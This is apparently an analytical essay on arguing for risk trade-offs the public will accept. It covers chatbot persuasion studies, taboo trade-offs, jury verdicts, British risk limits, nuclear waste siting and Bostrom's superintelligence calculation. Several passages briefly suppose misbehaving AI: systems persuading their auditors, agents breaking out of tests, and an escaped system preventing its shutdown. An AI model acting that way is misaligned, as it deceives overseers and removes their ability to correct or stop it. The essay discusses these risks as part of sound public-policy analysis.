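They tried this with six leading AI models and 4,088 Americans, using 65 policy proposals, 34 of them about chatbots themselves. People's views tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, including on the proposals about chatbots. Unlike the polls, however, the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. The result is mildly reassuring about ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show what a chatbot instructed to make people less afraid would do, because these chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone.

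A company could try to make such a campaign legitimate by being open about it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning before people talked to a persuasive chatbot, and a version that also explained the chatbot's motives. As the title indicates, the warnings made people harder to persuade. A company should therefore expect its chatbot to be less persuasive if it tells users that the chatbot is meant to make them less worried about AI, but keeping quiet about that aim would deceive them.

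The case for letting chatbots correct particular mistakes when somebody asks is much stronger. Someone who thinks AI agents have already taken over a power station should get an accurate answer, and so should someone who thinks agents have never broken out of a test. The chatbot should be as ready to raise concern as to lower it, and outsiders should be able to read its instructions and check its claims.

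A chatbot's statements are poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion to influence the people who audit them. A safe system and a dangerous one might then offer the same reassurance, so users would learn nothing from it. They would learn more from independent evaluators who publish what the system did in their tests.

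## How to argue for trade-offs the public will accept

Independent tests can show people how dangerous a technology is, but somebody still has to decide whether the danger is worth accepting. Governments often do this with cost-benefit analysis. The method is sensible because no government can spend without limit on every danger, but putting a price on preventing a death angers many people, even when the calculations are right.

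### Money against lives

A taboo trade-off, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term, exchanges something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave 228 people a story about a hospital manager. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other, he had to choose which of two boys would get the only available liver. The story also said whether he decided quickly or after long thought. The researchers combined people's reactions into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

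| Robert's decision | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Spends the $1 million on other hospital needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Spends the $1 million on Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Gives the only liver to Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Gives the only liver to the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When Robert had to choose which boy got the liver, people hardly cared whom he picked, and they thought better of him if he agonised over the choice. When he had to choose between Johnny and the money, agonising made him look worse, even if he saved the boy. A manager who takes a week to decide that saving a child is worth $1 million has shown that he was willing to consider keeping the money instead. Regulators who publish a long and careful analysis of what a life is worth may get the same reaction.

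What people consider taboo depends partly on their politics. In another of the experiments, conservative, liberal and socialist students were outraged by the idea of buying and selling votes, body organs or the right to adopt a child. Libertarians barely minded, though the experiment included only 12.

Equipment and doctors also save lives. If Robert could say that the $1 million would pay for operations on ten other children, he would be choosing between lives, and people would probably judge him less harshly. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as a tragic choice or a routine one. The liver experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because its two versions described different dilemmas rather than rewording the same one.

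Presenting a choice as lives against lives is honest only if the money would save the other lives. A government that cuts a safety programme to lower taxes is trading lives for money, and voters will resent it more if they find this out for themselves.

Even an honest explanation may persuade few opponents. The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* quotes Tetlock's finding that politicians who explain a complicated trade-off gain little approval from the other side, but have an advantage among people who are "deeply ambivalent". That may be enough when undecided voters determine the outcome.

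### Juries that punished the arithmetic

Companies have faced this anger in court. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and are added to the compensation for victims. Six people had been severely burned when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The victims' lawyers said a safer fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. A company memo had put the benefit of preventing deaths from fuel fires at about $2.20 per new car.

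*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes two experiments that tested whether jurors would have looked more favorably on a better analysis. Nearly 700 jury-eligible Americans read about a carmaker that had declined to spend $40 million on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten deaths. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided.

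| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $3 million, as the government did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
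| An analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had made cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company paid most when it followed the government's method. Viscusi suggests that jurors anchored on the company's figure of $3 million and felt they had to exceed it to teach the company a lesson.

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thinks the results may also reflect a clash of values. All the participants knew that people had died, so hindsight alone can't explain why the awards differed. The accounts differed in the company's reasons for not spending the money. Many people think knowingly accepting a death is worse than carelessly overlooking a danger, and the law often treats it as worse too.

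The jurors may also have been right about the cars. Viscusi points out that General Motors valued a life at only about $200,000. At the $7 million that economists' research suggested by the time of the trial, the safer tank would have been worth $77 per car, nine times its cost. The imaginary carmaker's decision also looks poor by later standards. It refused to spend $4 million per life saved, but by 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million, and inflation explains only part of the difference.

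Punishing companies for analysing risks can make products more dangerous. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars because of faulty ignition switches, which had caused at least 13 deaths. The company had told staff to avoid the word "defect", and its 315-page investigation mentioned no systematic safety study of the switch. Viscusi blames this silence on earlier verdicts that punished companies for analysing risks. That is plausible, although a company with a dangerous product has other reasons not to write things down.

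Viscusi wants the law to stop plaintiffs from using a sound analysis against the company that made it. This might encourage more analysis, but it would also keep jurors from learning what the company knew. A less drastic remedy is to explain the decision better. In the explanation that worked best in the experiment, the company said that similar studies had led to stronger doors and stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. This presented the decision as a choice between ways to save lives, rather than between lives and money. Three-quarters of the participants still wanted to punish the company.

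### What makes a risk tolerable

People accept some fairly large risks without anger. Around 1990, a British woman who wanted a child faced roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from pregnancy or childbirth, and this deterred few women. The same woman might fight a chemical factory that put her at equal risk, because somebody else chose to build it and will take most of the profit, whereas she chose the pregnancy and will benefit from it herself. She can also see a doctor about the pregnancy but can't inspect the factory's valves. If she later decides that the factory is too dangerous to live near, she may have trouble selling her house.

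Her objections concern consent, benefit, fairness, control and irreversibility. Chauncey Starr's accident statistics suggested in 1969 that consent matters, and students in Paul Slovic's research trusted a nuclear plant much more when local people could shut it down. Meeting any of these objections doesn't by itself make a factory safer, but it gives residents a reason to tolerate the remaining danger.

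Britain has tried to combine these concerns with numerical limits. In 1986 the head of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the industrial safety regulator, to publish the levels of nuclear risk it considered tolerable. HSE's revised answer, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is.

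| One person's yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE set a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for people living near a new nuclear power station. It estimated that the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining carry a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000, and that the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home is 1 in 1 million. A 1 in 1 million event is about as likely as picking one particular grain at random from a pound of sugar.

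Most of the arguments are about the middle band, where a company must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* uses the same three bands for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Suppose a gas store exposes each of 400 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death each year. This is within the limit for the public but above the broadly acceptable level, so the company has to look for improvements. Over 25 years, the expected number of deaths is 400 × 25 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2.

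A second wall around the tank would cost £300,000 and cut the risk to 1 in 200,000, preventing 0.15 expected deaths and leaving 0.05. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* put the value of preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001. At that value, the wall's benefit is £150,000, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The law is stricter. It sets no exact ratio of cost to benefit, but if inspectors required a company to spend up to three times the benefit, the limit would be £450,000 and the company would have to build the wall. Burying the tank would remove the risk entirely, but the company could refuse because the £5 million cost is 25 times the £200,000 benefit.

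The neighbours gain more from this system than from a simple comparison of costs and benefits, because the company has to show why it should not spend more. But the limits don't distinguish between occasional single deaths and one accident that kills everybody in a town. Either could produce a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and most people mind the second more. HSE later added a criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site should have a yearly chance of less than 1 in 5,000.

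HSE also makes exceptions when the public wants something stricter. After four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, it consulted the public about licensing companies that run such activities. The historical risk was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. People wanted the licences anyway, and the rules took effect in 1996. The rules might have failed a cost-benefit analysis, but parents who entrust their children to a company can reasonably expect more care than the average risk would justify.

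Britain is now revising the nuclear part of this system. In a 2026 consultation, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) proposed replacing its numerical targets with "risk indicators". The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* reports that a taskforce wants the government itself to define tolerable nuclear risk, with advice from an expert panel. One advantage of this plan is that voters can remove a government. But HSE wrote in 1992 that such judgements were "not matters for experts alone", and ministers who simply copied the panel's numbers would leave out the people who bear the risk.

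### Paying a village to take nuclear waste

Offering to pay residents who would bear a risk for everyone else's benefit can make them less willing to accept it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a store for low- and medium-level nuclear waste, and 50.8% said yes. The researchers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the government also paid every resident between about $2,000 and $6,500 a year. Support fell to 24.6%. When the researchers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

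Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many villagers had agreed out of a sense of duty, and that the offer of money made agreeing seem like a sale instead. Few respondents said they took the large payment as a sign of great danger, which is another possible explanation. The villagers may also have wanted to show an interviewer that nobody could buy them, which is easy to do in a survey. When the developer later offered real payments to the community as a whole, the village voted in favour, but voters in the surrounding canton rejected the project in 1995 and 2002.

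Finland's experience also suggests that the form of the payment matters. Finnish law gives a municipality an absolute veto over a nuclear facility. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a deep store for spent nuclear fuel. Posiva, the waste company, had agreed to rent an old manor house from the municipality and lend it money for a new home for the elderly. Eurajoki had also hosted two reactors for about 20 years and collected taxes from them, so its residents were used to the industry, and a town without reactors might well have voted no.

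In 2010 Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to volunteer for a similar store, and 22 showed interest. They could withdraw during the years of study that followed. In November 2024 the organisation chose a site in north-western Ontario, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue. In Ignace's poll, 77% were in favour. But the site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace, and another First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court because the organisation had not treated it as a host. People along the transport routes had no veto either. A developer that asks for consent has to decide whose consent counts, and it can make agreement easier by asking only the communities likely to support it.

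Spending money without local consent has often worked badly. From 1980 the United States encouraged groups of states to build shared sites for low-level radioactive waste. Gregory's *Incorporating Value Trade-offs* puts the cost at more than $600 million. The groups took more than 30 years to open their first new site, in Texas.

### A citizens' panel on two reactors

South Korea's president Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 having promised to stop building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The builders had already spent about 1.6 trillion won (around $1.4 billion at the time) and finished nearly 30% of the work. Moon suspended construction and let a panel of citizens decide. An independent committee surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500 of them to reflect the country's range of ages, regions and opinions. The panel members studied material from both sides, and 471 completed a final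 three-day meeting in October.

| Survey of the panel | Resume construction | Stop it | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the final meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the final meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final choice between the two | 59.5% | 40.5% | Not offered |

Both sides gained supporters, with about two-thirds of the net shift out of the undecided group going to resuming construction. Yet when asked about the long term, 53.2% of the panel wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power and only 9.7% wanted it to rely more. The government let construction resume but kept its plan to reduce the country's use of nuclear power.

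Although the dispute was bitter, more than nine in ten panel members said they would respect the result even if they disagreed with it. But stopping would have meant writing off the money already spent, so the vote doesn't show that the same people would have approved two new reactors. The panel also represented the whole country, and most South Koreans live far from Shin-Kori, so it could have outvoted the people nearest to the danger. Eurajoki's veto protected local people from being outvoted in this way.

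### Is superintelligence like surgery?

Bostrom's case for building superintelligence is a much more ambitious attempt to justify a risk. He compares building it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. Critics of AI development often compare it instead to Russian roulette, a pointless gamble with everyone's life.

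His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, and that if it works, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate a person could expect to live for 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

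The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on what success would bring and how much people would value it. The table repeats the comparison under other assumptions.

| If superintelligence works | Highest risk of death worth taking |
|---|---|
| Everyone can expect 1,400 years | 97% |
| Everyone can expect 60 years | 33% |
| A person has a 1% chance of getting the 1,400 years and otherwise has 40 | 25% |
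| Everyone can expect 1,400 years, but each year counts 3% less than the year before | 44% |
| Everyone can expect 1,400 years but values them at only 10% more than 40 years | 9% |

Most people would find even the lower figures enormous. But if waiting would make the launch safer, the right comparison is with launching later, not with never launching. Suppose the risk is 90% today and will be 50% in five years. Launching today gives an average of 140 years of life, compared with 40 if the launch never happens. Waiting five years gives about 620, even after allowing for the people who die while waiting. Bostrom knows this, and most of his paper is about how long to wait.

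In his basic model of waiting, people should delay the launch as long as another year of safety research would save more lives than would be lost during that year. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a delay of about three years. The launch would then carry a risk of about 10%. Another year of research would cut that by only about two percentage points, and the model assumes that 2.5% of people would die during that year.

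That death rate is about three times too high. Bostrom gets it by turning an average of 40 remaining years into the same yearly risk of death for everyone, as if a child and a 90-year-old were equally likely to die next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. With realistic death rates, the same formula gives a delay of about eight years, and the risk at launch falls to between 3% and 4%. His argument against waiting for centuries still holds after this correction, but launching within a few years becomes harder to defend.

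Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He acknowledges that it leaves out who would receive the benefits. He also accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable, and that it might make sense to wait for decades if ordinary medicine became able to slow ageing.

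In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds these caveats inadequate. He complains that Bostrom can always say he was only working out what follows from one point of view, while politicians and AI companies treat the result as advice. Much of the influence of Bostrom's paper will probably come from the surgery comparison, which is easy to remember without the assumptions behind it.

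Häggström's main objection is about consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. Surgeons ask patients before they operate, and one patient's refusal doesn't stop another from having the operation. A company that launched superintelligence would be making the decision for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

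Waiting lacks universal consent too. A woman of 85 with heart failure might gladly take a 10% risk, and a ban would take that chance away from her. People who favour a pause should admit that this is a real loss. But a government that waits can change its mind next year, while nobody can reverse an extinction, and that is a good reason to require more agreement for launching than for waiting.

Counting future people changes the calculation even more. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death, so that 62 million people die for each year it is delayed. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If 100 billion people who might live later also count, a reduction of 0.06 points is enough. Häggström cares about these people and finds it odd that Bostrom, who did much to make philosophers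 think about them, left them out. Governments seldom give future people anything like equal weight, so the narrower calculation is worth doing, but it is a poor basis for a decision that could prevent those people from ever existing.

### How much AI risk would people accept?

Häggström thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. His guess is reasonable, but he gives no data. Pollsters mostly ask people whether they are worried, not how much risk they would accept for a particular gain. CBS News, for example, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Someone with that worry might accept a risk of 1 in 100, or only 1 in 1 million.

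Choices about ordinary medical treatment offer some indirect evidence. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. This shows, as Bostrom argues, that old people value their lives, but it also suggests that many people would not risk much of the life they have for a better one.

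Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He allows for this by assuming a moderate level of caution, estimated in health economics. In a simple choice between 40 more years of life and 1,400, someone that cautious would still accept about a 93% risk of death to get the 1,400. But the estimate comes from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds for 1,400 years. Someone who would refuse even a 1% risk treats 1,400 years as worth at most about 1% more than the life they expect now. That may seem strange, but they may also doubt that anyone can deliver the extra years.

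Economic models don't settle how much risk is acceptable either. In 2024, the economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for very fast economic growth. He got about one in three if people's satisfaction kept rising fairly steadily as they got richer, but only a few percent if it levelled off sooner.

Evan Hubinger estimates a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, or about 1% a year. That is about 100 times the limit that British safety rules set on risk to the public, and the limit was never meant for a danger that could kill everyone at once. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate and still wants to continue developing AI has to explain why it deserves such a large exception.

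A proper survey would offer people a series of choices, such as a cure for most cancers with a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, or the same cure ten years later with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Immediate answers might not mean much, since many people pay little attention to the difference between small probabilities. It would be better to ask a panel like South Korea's, before and after its members had studied the evidence.

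### A public argument, worked through

Suppose that a government wants to keep an old reactor running for five more years while it builds wind farms and power lines. Closing the reactor now would mean burning more coal. All the numbers here are invented. Coal smoke would kill about 60 people a year, or 300 in total. The reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a severe accident, or about 1 in 2,000 over five years. Such an accident might kill 2,000 people and force 100,000 from their homes. The reactor's expected toll is therefore one death, or ten if the inspectors have underestimated the risk tenfold. A minister could say this to the people who live nearby:

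> "If we close the reactor now, we expect coal smoke to kill about 300 people across the region over the next five years, most of them old or ill. If we keep it open, there is about a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that could kill 2,000 people and force 100,000 to leave their homes. You would bear most of that danger, and you would get no more of the electricity than anybody else. We think keeping the reactor open is much less risky, even if our inspectors have underestimated the chance of an accident by a factor of ten. It is also cheaper for us. Your council can refuse. If it agrees, we will pay for a new clinic here, and you will choose an engineer who can inspect the plant at any time and publish what they find. We will close the reactor early if the cracks in its pressure vessel grow beyond the limit we are publishing today, if the operator misses a safety deadline, or as soon as the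 new power lines are ready. Otherwise, it will close in five years unless your council votes to keep it open."

The minister compares the lives at risk under each option and admits that the plan saves money before a journalist reports it. The residents can check most of the promises. They may still refuse, perhaps because they would rather accept a small share of the coal smoke than any chance of losing their town. The government would then have to close the reactor and explain to the rest of the region why its air was getting worse.

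An AI company could not yet make this speech about superintelligence. It has no agreed figure to replace 1 in 2,000, and it can't offer every town a veto. It also could not promise to shut the system down if something went wrong, because a system that escaped human control might prevent this. The conditions for reversing the decision would have to apply before the launch, while people could still stop it. The company could publish those conditions years in advance and name an independent evaluator with the power to block the launch.
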